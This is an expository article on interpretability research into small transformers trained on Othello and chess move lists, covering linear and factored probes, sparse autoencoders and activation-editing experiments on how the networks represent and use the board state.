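# Board-state models and local move rules in transformers trained on Othello and chess

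## Othello, chess and models trained only on lists of moves

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts the next move in a game of Othello from the moves played so far. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built it to study what language models learn from predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text. Models trained this way can write basic code and solve logic puzzles, and researchers disagree about what they have learned that makes this possible. Some suspect the models have learned "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between tokens that does not reflect the process behind the text. Others think that next-token prediction can lead a network to form an internal model of that process, since such a model would be very useful for prediction.

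The disagreement matters in practice because correlations that hold in the training data may fail on inputs unlike it, and a network that relies on them could then make errors without warning.

The question is hard to settle with ordinary text, because nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a paragraph and compare it with what is inside the network. A board game makes this much easier. The "world" is the position on the board, which a short program can compute exactly from the moves, and the rules determine whether a predicted move is legal. But Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World*, warns that Othello is far simpler than language, and that Othello-GPT probably has more capacity than its task needs while language models have less. Applying conclusions about Othello-GPT to language models is therefore speculative.

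Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. In reinforcement learning, it means an explicit model of how the world changes from one step to the next. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), a study of similar networks trained on Othello variants with altered rules, reports that recent work has converged on a different working definition, an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generates the data. In Othello, the hidden state is the board state, meaning what is on each of the 64 squares at a given point in the game. Li and colleagues also asked whether the network uses such a representation when it predicts a move, which this definition does not require.

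### The rules, and three moves of a game

Othello uses an 8×8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs fill the centre squares at the start, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a move must "outflank" at least one opposing disc. An unbroken straight row of the opponent's discs must lie between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The row can run horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and one move can outflank several rows at once. The player then flips every outflanked disc to their own colour. A player passes only when they have no legal move. The game ends when neither side can move, and the player with more discs wins. Discs never move or leave the board, so a game has at most 60 moves.

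In the Othello-GPT papers letters name rows and numbers name columns, so C5 is the square in the third row and fifth column. Black has four possible opening moves: C5, D6, E3 and F4. These fit a starting position with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. (The federation's own sample game begins from the mirror image, with C4, D3, E6 and F5 as the openings, but the game is otherwise the same.)

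Suppose Black opens with C5. Directly below it is White's disc on D5, and below that is Black's disc on E5. The white disc is now caught between two black ones, so Black flips it. White can reply at C4, C6 or E6. Here is one way the game could go on:

| Move | Player | Discs flipped | Colour of D4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | black |
| C5 | Black | D5 | black |
| C4 | White | D4 | white |
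| C3 | Black | C4 and D4 | black |

Othello-GPT receives this game only as the list "C5, C4, C3". The disc on D4 has changed colour twice, but D4 is not in the list and never can be, because it starts filled and players only move to empty squares. A square is occupied if it is in the list or is one of the central four, so occupancy is easy to work out. The colour of a disc is much harder to work out, because it depends on which discs every earlier move flipped, and those flips depended on the colours at the time. Nanda considers the board much harder to compute in Othello than in chess because a single move can change discs far from where it lands.

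*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the legality of a move as a global property of the board, which no simple feature of the preceding move can settle. It is right about the preceding move, but "global" is a little strong, because whether C3 is legal depends only on C3 and the squares on the straight lines running out from it. Earlier moves affect legality by determining the colours of the discs on those lines. A network that had those colours could therefore check the legality of each square with a limited set of conditions on nearby lines.

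### How the network works

Li and colleagues gave the network as few built-in assumptions as they could. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. A token identifies a square but doesn't encode the disc's colour or the neighbouring squares, so the network has to learn from training even that C4 lies directly below B4. The network never receives the rules or a picture of the board.

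Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It first turns each move in the list into a vector of 512 numbers. The vector then passes through 8 layers, numbered 0 to 7, and every layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream, and each position in the move list has its own. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write a layer as two additions to the stream $x$:

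$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h=1}^{8} \text{Att}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The layer's 8 attention heads make the first addition. Each head compresses the residual stream at the current position and at each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of the results, and adds it to the stream at the current position. The weights depend on the input, so a head can draw mostly on certain moves. Information passes between positions only through attention, and only from earlier moves to later ones.

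The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons that works on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a fixed non-linear function. The result is how strongly the neuron "fires", and the neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that result. A neuron can therefore detect a condition and push the stream in a particular direction when the condition holds.

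After layer 7, a final matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into one score for every possible move. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The numbers the network computes along the way, in the stream and in the neurons, are called activations. The network computes them using about 25.3 million fixed weights, according to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026).

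A game of 60 moves yields 59 predictions: the second move from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of whichever move came next in the recorded game, whether or not it helped the player win.

### Two sets of games and how often the predictions are legal

Li and colleagues trained two versions of Othello-GPT. The championship model learned from human tournament games in two online collections, one with 7,605 games and the other with 132,921. The researchers set aside a random fifth of these games for validation, which left about 112,000 for training. The synthetic model learned from 20 million computer-generated games in which both sides played random legal moves.

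The papers describe the random games slightly differently. Li and colleagues write that they sampled uniformly from the leaves of the game tree, meaning all possible complete games. Nanda and Cao and colleagues describe a player who picks uniformly among the legal moves at each turn. The two methods are not quite equivalent, since sampling complete games would favour moves that leave more possible continuations. Under the second description, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability, so if there are ten legal moves, each should get 10%.

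Li and colleagues tested the models on games held out from training. After every partial game, they checked whether the model's most probable next move was legal. They ran the same check on an untrained network and on a network trained only on games that did not open with C5.

| Network | Training games | Top prediction illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | 93.29% |
| Championship model | about 112,000 human games | 5.17% |
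| Synthetic model | 20 million random games | 0.01% |
| Synthetic, no C5 opening | 20 million random games | 0.02% |

An error rate of 0.01% is about one illegal top choice in 170 full games. The championship model does far worse, plausibly because it was trained on less than a hundredth as many games. Another plausible reason is that expert players leave most legal moves unplayed because they are bad, so their games contain much less evidence about which moves the rules allow. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because the two training sets differ in both ways.

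Checking only the top prediction is a lenient test, because a network could put a legal move first and still spread some probability over illegal ones. Chawla and colleagues trained the same architecture afresh on 20 million ordinary Othello games and scored the whole distribution:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q)}{D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel U)}$$

Here $P$ is the true distribution over next moves, $Q$ is the network's prediction, $U$ gives every move on the board the same probability, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the second distribution is from the first. A perfect prediction scores 1, guessing uniformly scores 0, and the network averaged 0.995.

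But averages can hide the parts of a game where Othello-GPT does worse. Cao and colleagues added up the probability that the model gives to illegal moves at each point in 1,000 games. They counted moves onto occupied squares, moves that outflank nothing, and moves legal only for the other player. The total is low for most of the game but grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. A move sampled from the model at that point would be illegal about one time in fourteen.

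### The missing opening

Estimates put the Othello game tree at around 10<sup>58</sup>, so 20 million games cover almost none of it, but the held-out games might still resemble the training games closely enough for memory to help. To test whether memorisation explained these results, Li and colleagues trained the network without any game that starts with C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate on test sequences that were not in the training data rose only from 0.01% to 0.02%, which memory for whole sequences cannot explain.

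The test is limited because different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so some of the boards in the test games may well have come up in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the network receives only moves, so it had no boards to memorise directly. The network may also still rely on memory in the first few moves of a game, since, as Nanda and colleagues point out, the number of possible openings is limited.

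More importantly, memorised games are only the crudest kind of surface statistic. No game in the training data opens with C5, but players still fill that square later in other games. Any regularity that concerns a few squares rather than the whole sequence, such as "corners become playable only late in the game", would therefore carry over to games that open with C5. A handful of rules that loose are unlikely to get errors down to 0.02%, but a very large number of more precise ones might. The missing-opening test rules out a lookup table of games, but not a large collection of such rules.

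### Chess as the earlier testbed

The idea of using a board game came from work on chess. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) chose chess in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* because the exact state of the board is known at every point and because one form of chess notation can be used to test the model. This notation records a move as the square a piece leaves and the square where it lands, as in "f1b5", with one token for each square. A researcher can feed in the start of a game, add only "f1", and see which destination the network predicts. If there is a bishop on f1 and the network predicts g1, it has probably failed to track what kind of piece is there, since a bishop cannot move sideways. If it predicts g2, where the player's own pawn is standing, it has probably failed to track the pawn.

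Their best models, trained on 200,000 games, named a legal landing square at least about 97% of the time when prompted with the piece that actually moved next. This is good evidence that the network tracks the pieces somehow, but it comes entirely from the network's outputs. Li and colleagues went further by examining the activations themselves. They switched to Othello because its rules and board are simpler than those of chess, while its game tree is still far too large to memorise. Others have since tested more models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), for instance, ran the Othello task on seven language models, including GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2.

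### Encoded, used, computed

Looking inside the network raises three separate questions. Does it encode the board, meaning that someone could read the position from its activations? Does it use that encoding to predict moves? How does it compute the board from the moves, and the legal moves from the board?

Researchers test whether a model encodes the board by training probes, small classifiers that predict features such as the contents of one square from the model's activations. Probes on Othello-GPT succeed almost perfectly, but this alone does not show that the model computes the board or uses it to predict moves. Nanda gives the extreme case of a probe powerful enough to extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from it, which it could do even if the model had not. If the model does compute the board, the information the probe finds may still be a by-product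 that does not affect the output.

Researchers therefore need a separate test of whether the network uses the encoded board. They can change the activations while the network is running so that the probe reports a different board, then check whether the predicted moves become the legal moves for that board. If they do, the encoding affects the output.

If the answer to both questions is yes, Othello-GPT works in two steps: it updates the board, then uses the board to predict legal moves. Later papers often describe it this way, including *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). But as *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) points out, this only splits one black box into two. It leaves unexplained how the model computes the board from the moves and the legal moves from the board.

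Two programs could store the board in the same place and use it to choose moves, but compute it differently. One might have a single short routine for flipping discs, which it applies to any square in any direction. The other might have thousands of separate rules, each of which checks a few particular squares or moves and adds evidence for or against one conclusion, and then sum the results. A probe would read the same board from both programs, and editing that board would change their moves in the same way, so neither test can distinguish them. A network could therefore contain a board and rely on it, yet compute that board through something close to the long list of correlations that the sceptics had in mind.

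Lin and colleagues think Othello-GPT is closer to the second program, which they call a "bag of heuristics", but they cannot rule out that it also contains a compact algorithm. They see a possible clue in its illegal moves, which make up 0.01% of its top predictions. A simple program that followed the rules of Othello would never make these errors, but a large collection of rules that are each usually right could make them in rare positions where too many of the rules are wrong at once.

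## Reading the board from the model's activations

To find out whether Othello-GPT encodes the board, researchers run it on many games and save its activations, usually the 512 numbers in the residual stream after a given layer. A separate program replays the same games and records what is on each square after every move. Each example pairs the 512 numbers with the true contents of one square, such as D4. The researchers train a probe to predict the contents from the numbers, keeping the network's weights fixed. They then test the probe on examples it was not trained on.

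The simplest probe is linear. For activations $x$, it computes

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $W$ is a grid of weights with 3 rows and 512 columns. Each row belongs to one possible answer, such as "black", "white" or "empty". The probe multiplies every activation by the matching weight in the row and adds up the results, which gives a score for that answer. Each row is also a direction in the space of activations, and activations that lie further along it get a higher score. With one probe per square, there are 64 × 3 = 192 directions.

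A two-layer probe has an extra step:

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 x))$$

Here $W_2$ computes weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and $W_1$ combines the results. This probe can respond to combinations of conditions, which a single weighted sum often can't. But a more powerful probe gives weaker evidence about the network, since the probe may be doing some of the computation itself.

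### Black, white and empty

Li and colleagues labelled the squares as a human player would, by colour. They trained both kinds of probe on the synthetic model, on the championship model and, as a control, on a network with random weights. These are the percentages of squares that the probes got wrong:

| Network | Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
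| Random weights | linear | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Random weights | two-layer | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Championship | linear | 24.2 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| Championship | two-layer | 12.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| Synthetic | linear | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Synthetic | two-layer | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

On average, only about 30 of the 64 squares are empty during a game, so always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. (A footnote in the paper gives this error as 47%, but that is the share of answers that would be right.) Probes on a random network do much better because the network still passes on some information about which moves are in the list, which is enough to work out which squares are occupied. Someone who knew exactly which squares were empty but guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong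 on half of the occupied squares, or about 26.5% of all squares. The random network's probes have an error rate close to that.

By this standard, the linear probes on the trained networks read the colours only slightly better than a coin toss. The two-layer probes do far better, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board in an essentially non-linear way. If the two-layer probe were powerful enough to compute the board from traces of the move list, it should also have done so on the random network, which serves as a control. But its error there was 26.2% at layer 6, against 1.7% for the synthetic model. This is strong evidence that training put information about colour into the activations, although a trained network might only pass on the move list in a form that a probe can use more easily.

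The errors also depend on how recently a square changed. Probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had changed neither very recently nor long ago. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the network is slow to register changes and later partly forgets them.

The pairs were split at random into training and validation sets, so positions from the same game could land in both. Later studies put all positions from a game in the same set and found accuracies at least as high, so this weakness probably mattered little.

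### Mine, yours and empty

Nanda and colleagues kept the linear probe but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. A baseline that picks the most common colour for each square at each turn gets 61.8%.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same pattern in a network of this size that they trained themselves. Their linear probes' accuracy stayed near 75% in every layer with black and white labels, but rose from 90.8% in layer 0 to 99.5% by layer 5 with the relative labels.

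The labels make such a difference because a disc's colour depends on two facts at once, whose disc it is and whose turn it is:

| Player to move | Whose disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
| Black | yours | white |
| White | mine | white |
| White | yours | black |

Suppose the activations contain a number $m$, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and a number $t$, which is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A linear probe for "black" has to find weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ so that the score $am + bt + c$ is positive in the first and last rows and negative in the middle two. Adding the scores for the first and last rows, and then those for the middle rows, gives

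$$(a+b+c) + (-a-b+c) = 2c > 0$$

$$(-a+b+c) + (a-b+c) = 2c < 0$$

These conditions contradict each other, so no such weights exist. The relationship is an exclusive-or, which a hidden layer can compute with two units. $\text{ReLU}(m+t-1)$ is positive only when both numbers are +1, and $\text{ReLU}(-m-t-1)$ only when both are −1, so their sum is positive exactly when the disc is black. The two-layer probes of Li and colleagues could therefore have succeeded by combining the relative label with the turn. Their measurements were sound, but the board representation that seemed non-linear is linear when discs are given relative labels.

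Relative labels are counterintuitive. In the example game from the previous section (C5, C4, C3), E5 stays black throughout, but its label changes every turn because the player to move changes. D4 changes colour twice, but its label is "yours" after each of the three moves. Any disc that has just been flipped is labelled "yours", because it now belongs to the player who flipped it and the other player is to move.

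These labels are convenient for the network, however. Hazineh and colleagues point out that the rules for legal moves refer only to a player's own discs and the opponent's. A network that predicts moves for both players can therefore use one set of conditions, whereas absolute colours would require two.

To account for whose turn it is, Nanda and colleagues alternate the labels on odd and even turns. This can fail after a pass, because the move list doesn't record passes and the same colour moves twice in a row. Cao and colleagues instead replayed each game to find whose turn it was. Their linear probe still classified 99.4% of squares correctly at layer 5, so the result doesn't depend on alternating the labels.

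At 99.6%, the probe misreads about one square in every four boards. Nanda and colleagues found that errors become more common near the end of the game. Their result also changed what "linear" means in this debate. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and give the example of a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity. A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong labels.

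### Reading what a move has just changed

The network encodes which discs the latest move flipped, as well as the board itself. Nanda and colleagues show this with another probe, which predicts whether the disc on a given square was flipped. Most squares don't flip on any one move, and a probe could be highly accurate by always answering "not flipped", so they report the F1 score. This combines the share of predicted flips that are real with the share of real flips that the probe finds. It rises from about 75% in the earliest layer to 97% in layer 5.

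The network cannot update the board by applying each move's flips one after another, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only 8 layers. Nanda and colleagues call the network's encoding of flipped discs unexpected and treat it as a clue to how the network computes the board.

A more controlled test by Cao and colleagues shows that the encoding tracks individual disc flips, so the probes' high average accuracy is unlikely to come mostly from how often each square tends to be "mine" at a given stage of the game. They took 1,000 moves that each flipped exactly one disc, and paired each with another legal move by the same player in the same position that did not flip that disc. The two games in each pair were identical except for the last move. The probe's score for "mine" relative to "yours" on that disc's square differed by about 14 between the two, which multiplies the odds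 by more than a million. The test was still limited to moves from ordinary random games.

### Smaller networks and other architectures

Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with one to eight layers to find out how large a network must be to encode the board. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, produced legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read much of the board from one-layer networks, so a network can encode a readable board without being deep enough to play almost perfectly. At any given layer, probes were about as accurate on shallow networks as on deep ones, so the first layer of an eight-layer network holds roughly as much of the board as the only layer of a one-layer network.

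Yuan and Søgaard tested whether the result extends to other architectures in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). They trained GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 on Othello games, each with and without earlier training on language. With the full synthetic dataset, every version chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on language often made the models worse at Othello, especially when they had few games to learn from.

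Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes because a classifier can pick up spurious correlations and shows little about how the model arranges its information overall. They compare pairs of models instead. They run two models on the same games, take the activations from the final layer of each, $F_1$ and $F_2$, and look for the linear map that best turns one set into the other:

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert WF_1 - F_2 \rVert$$

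They then measure how closely the mapped vectors point in the same direction, with 100% for a perfect match. The supervised version uses information about which vectors come from the same point in the same game, while the unsupervised version matches the two sets without it. The scores range from 69% to 97%, although the abstract gives a figure of up to 99%. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier probes.

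But unlike a probe, the method never compares the activations with the board. Two models trained on the same task could have similar activations for many reasons. For example, both might encode the number of moves so far or the latest move. A model also computes its predictions directly from its final-layer activations, so models that predict similar moves are likely to have similar activations there whether or not they represent the board.

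The models they compared also played poorly. They had learned from only 20,000 games, and the ones trained on synthetic games chose an illegal move between 27% and 38% of the time. It is also unclear what a higher score means. The match between BART and Mistral on synthetic games was 79% with supervision and 97% without it. Supervision gives the procedure more information, so one would expect the supervised score to be higher if the score simply measured how well two models' representations agree.

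Their work shows that the behaviour is not limited to one architecture. They also plotted which squares have the most similar embeddings, and in their examples the square most similar to the predicted move was next to it on the board. This suggests that the models learn something about the layout of the squares, but it gives little evidence about whether they encode which discs are on them.

### A shared code for the squares

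Ordinary linear probes treat the 192 directions as unrelated. The direction for "D4 is mine" could in principle have nothing in common with the one for "D5 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether all 192 can be built from a smaller set of shared parts. Their probe gives each square $s$ its own vector $r_s$ of 52 numbers and each label $c$ a vector $f_c$ of 2 numbers. It scores each combination as

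$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c$$

where $B$ is a 52 × 2 grid of numbers that the probe computes from the activations by weighted sums. Every square uses the same two-number code for its contents. One axis of that code separates empty from occupied squares and the other separates "mine" from "yours".

This factored probe reads the board with 99% accuracy using 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison under matched conditions and got 99.2% for the factored probe and 99.4% for the linear ones. To test whether any compression would do as well, Lee and colleagues also compressed the linear probes with a standard method that assumes no split into squares and labels. With about as many parameters as the factored probe, the compressed probes were only 85% accurate, and they needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%.

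The difference in size somewhat overstates the structure. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a linear probe needs just two directions per square, or 65,536 parameters. The comparison with plain compression also slightly favors the factored probe, which reads 52 × 2 = 104 combinations of activations, while a compressed probe of equal size reads only 80.

The arrangement of the square vectors is more convincing evidence. Li and colleagues had plotted the weights of their probes and seen a rough outline of the board's grid, but a jumbled version of it also appeared for a random network. Lee and colleagues later found that about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors are also its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. When they replaced the network's activations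 with random codes for the same boards, this figure fell to 24%, so the game's statistics and the design of the probe account for part of the pattern but not all of it.

Edits made through the factored code also changed the predicted moves as expected, even when they altered several squares at once. Lee and colleagues claim only that the directions can be factored this way, not that the network itself uses the factors. Both a single routine that handles every square alike and a large collection of separate rules could produce results in a shared format, so the factored code does not favour either account of how the network computes the board.

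### Looking for the board without labels

All of these probes depend on a researcher knowing what to look for. In a language model, nobody has a full list of what the network might represent, so researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which find features without labels. An autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

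$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

Its training penalises approximation errors and the use of many features at once. This is meant to make each feature $f_i$ stand for one meaningful thing. Othello is a good test because probes have already shown that the board can be read from the model's activations.

Early results were discouraging. In one experiment from early 2024, probes could find 180 features that each reliably classified the contents of a square, but an autoencoder with 1,024 features learned only 9 of them. All 9 separated empty squares from occupied ones, the easy part of the task. Changing the autoencoder and using an earlier layer raised the number to 33. The network was a weaker replica of Othello-GPT that predicted illegal moves about 5% of the time, but other researchers got very similar results with the original.

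A more encouraging study from about the same time, *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), describes features for every type of property that probes had found, including "own piece", "opponent's piece", "empty" and "legal move". Its autoencoders worked on the separate outputs of the attention and MLP blocks instead of the running total in the residual stream. This does not contradict the early count, because finding an example of each type is much easier than finding features for every square.

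Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, turned the question into two scores and trained more than 500 autoencoders on Othello and as many on chess. Coverage takes each property, such as "D4 is mine", finds the single feature that predicts it best, and averages the F1 scores. Reconstruction uses all the features together. It first notes which properties each feature predicts with at least 95% precision, then rebuilds the board from whichever features are active. The best results for Othello were:

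| Method | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Together, the features therefore contain almost the whole board, but often not as one feature per square. The scoring may partly explain the low coverage. Cao and colleagues found that the evaluation code averages over 192 properties, although only 128 of them can score above zero, so coverage cannot exceed 0.667. If this also affected the 0.52, the corrected value would be 0.78. The linear probe's 0.99 is above that limit, so the two coverage figures may not be comparable.

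A likely reason for the remaining gap is that the penalty on active features favours features that combine several squares. When neighbouring discs often have the same owner, one feature for the whole group incurs a smaller penalty than a separate feature for each square. In the early experiment, for example, one feature fired when F2 to F6 were all white. Such features may reflect patterns that the network itself uses, or they may just let the autoencoder describe the activations with fewer active features. The scores cannot distinguish these possibilities.

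The outcome also depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. Cao and colleagues compared eight types with similar numbers of active features and found reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) nevertheless recommends autoencoders over linear probes, arguing that autoencoders give more robust and better separated features while probes mainly detect whatever helps with classification. That may be a good reason to use autoencoders for exploration, but the evidence favours probes for recovering a board that researchers already know how to describe. It also shows that a network may encode a property even when an autoencoder has no feature for it.

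### What an accurate probe leaves open

Linear probes can read much of the board from the one-layer networks, but when Hazineh and colleagues edited that encoding, the predicted moves did not change accordingly. These networks seem to encode the board without using that encoding to choose their moves, which are mostly legal. In a network with four layers and a single attention head, similar edits did change the predicted moves accordingly. Probe accuracy in the first layer was about the same in both cases, so it could not have revealed the difference.

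Cao and colleagues warn more broadly that a network may allow near-perfect decoding of the board while relying on memorised statistics of its training games. Their example is the championship model, which in later tests treated identical positions differently depending on the moves that led to them. The example is imperfect because the two-layer probes of Li and colleagues misread at least 9.4% of squares in that model. The warning also applies to the synthetic model, because a probe's accuracy is an average over games like those in training and depends only on the final encoding.

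A probe also does not show how the network computed the board. After the moves C5, C4 and C3, the probe could correctly read D4 as "yours" whether the network used a general routine to follow the diagonal from C3 through D4 to E5 or applied a rule specific to D4 and a few squares around it.

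## Editing the board inside the model

To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board it encodes, researchers run it on a real game and alter its activations partway through, so that the probe's output changes for one square. They then check whether the predicted moves are legal on the altered board. The input moves stay the same, so any change in the predictions must come from the edit.

Take the position after Black opens with C5. Black has discs on C5, D4, D5 and E5, White has one on E4, and it is White's turn. Suppose an edit makes the disc on D5 white:

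| Board | Legal moves for White |
|---|---|
| Real (D5 black) | C4, C6, E6 |
| Edited (D5 white) | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

C6 is no longer legal because it depended entirely on outflanking D5. The three new moves each trap a black disc against the new white one: B5 outflanks C5, D3 outflanks D4 and F5 outflanks E5. Random damage to the activations would be very unlikely to produce exactly these changes.

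### Two ways to change a square

Li and colleagues kept the trained probe fixed and adjusted the activations until it read the altered board:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $B'$ is the altered board, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the probe $p$ assigns low probability to the state of each square in $B'$. Each step of size $\alpha$ moves the activations closer to values that the probe decodes as $B'$.

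The edit changes only the activations at the latest move, so attention in later layers can still bring in unedited information from earlier moves. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4, and the next layer flipped it back. They therefore repeated the edit after each later layer, and eventually the network stopped undoing it. Starting after layer 3 and continuing to layer 7 worked best. Starting earlier disturbs layers that do not yet represent the board reliably, while starting later leaves too few layers to compute the legal moves for the edited board.

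With linear probes, Nanda and colleagues could replace the gradient steps with one addition per layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha w$$

The vector $w$ is the probe's direction for the new contents of the square. In the example above, White is about to move, so the edit would add the direction for "D5 is mine". This raises the probe's score for that label by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$. It also changes the score for any other direction $v$ by $\alpha\, v \cdot w$, which is zero only if $v$ and $w$ are at right angles.

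Directions for neighbouring squares often overlap, so editing one square can also change another. Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations* gives an example from a replica trained on 5 million random games. Flipping A1 from white to black should not have affected the legal moves, but the edit also flipped B2, and the network then gave a low probability to B4, which was still legal. This prediction was wrong for the intended board but consistent with the board the probe decoded after the edit, which is further evidence that the predictions follow the encoding.

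### How well the edits work

Both groups score an edit by counting errors. If the altered board has $N$ legal moves, they compare those moves with the network's $N$ most probable moves. The error is the number of predicted moves that are illegal (false positives) plus the number of legal moves missing from the prediction (false negatives).

In the example, $N$ is 5. Without an edit, the network's top five would be C4, C6 and E6 plus two moves to which it gives almost no probability. If those two are also illegal on the altered board, there are three false positives and three false negatives, for a score of 6. Nanda and colleagues report these averages over 1,000 test cases each:

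| Change | No edit | Gradient method | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Edit the board after move 30 | 1.99 | – | 0.11 |
| Undo one of the latest flips | 1.69 | – | 0.49 |

Both sets contain $N$ moves, so each wrong move in the prediction takes the place of a right one and adds 2 to the count. An average of 0.10 means that at most 5 edits in 100 left any mistake. The count doesn't reflect how much probability each move gets, but Li and colleagues also compared the gradient method's predicted probabilities with an even split among the legal moves and found a similar pattern.

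Erasing a piece from the network's internal board directly contradicts the input, because the square's token is still in the move list and an occupied square in Othello never becomes empty again. After the edit, the network nevertheless predicts moves as if nobody had played there.

The last row gives the result for the "flipped" direction, which marks the discs that the latest move turned over. Nanda and colleagues subtracted it for one such disc and checked whether the predictions matched a board where that disc had not flipped. Errors fell by 71%, compared with 96% for an ordinary flip. The direction clearly affects the output, but this doesn't show that the network uses flips separately from the board. A disc that has just flipped is always "yours", so the "flipped" and "yours" directions may overlap, and subtracting one may partly subtract the other.

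Edits can also show which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of a chosen move fell. For the synthetic model, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. When a move outflanked several discs in a row, only the one next to the new disc mattered. This matches the rules, since changing the owner of any disc further along still leaves at least one to flip. In the championship model, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense for a network trained to predict experts' choices.

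### Boards that no game can reach

The edited board in the example could not occur in a real game. After the first move of any game, Black has four discs and White has one, but the edited board has three and two. Li and colleagues tested such boards separately:

| Altered board | Errors with no edit | Errors after edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

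Edits that produce unreachable boards matter because no real game leads to those boards, so the network must combine the contents of individual squares in a way that it never needed to in training. An edit that produces a reachable board could instead push the activations towards those of a real game, and the network could then predict moves that it associates with that game or with the position as a whole.

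Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, checked this more carefully. They flipped one disc in each of 1,000 positions after 20 moves, then searched exhaustively for a legal game ending on the altered board. They found one for 441 of the boards, proved that none exists for 555, and could not settle the other 4. Edits worked about equally well on reachable and unreachable boards.

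This rules out memorized whole positions as the explanation, but the model could still be using a large set of local rules. A rule that checks only C6, D5 and E4 applies in the same way whether or not the full position could arise in a legal game.

### Whether repeated edits overpower the network

Both methods edit several layers in a row. If the network normally combines the board with another source of information, such as a shortcut from the move list, repeated edits could override that source and make the board look like the only cause. Chawla and colleagues, who edit all eight layers, acknowledge that this "may over-intervene".

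Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers before the predictions changed properly. They suggest that information from earlier layers may remain in the residual stream, or that later layers may undo the edit. Either would mean that the network stores the board in more than one place or can restore it.

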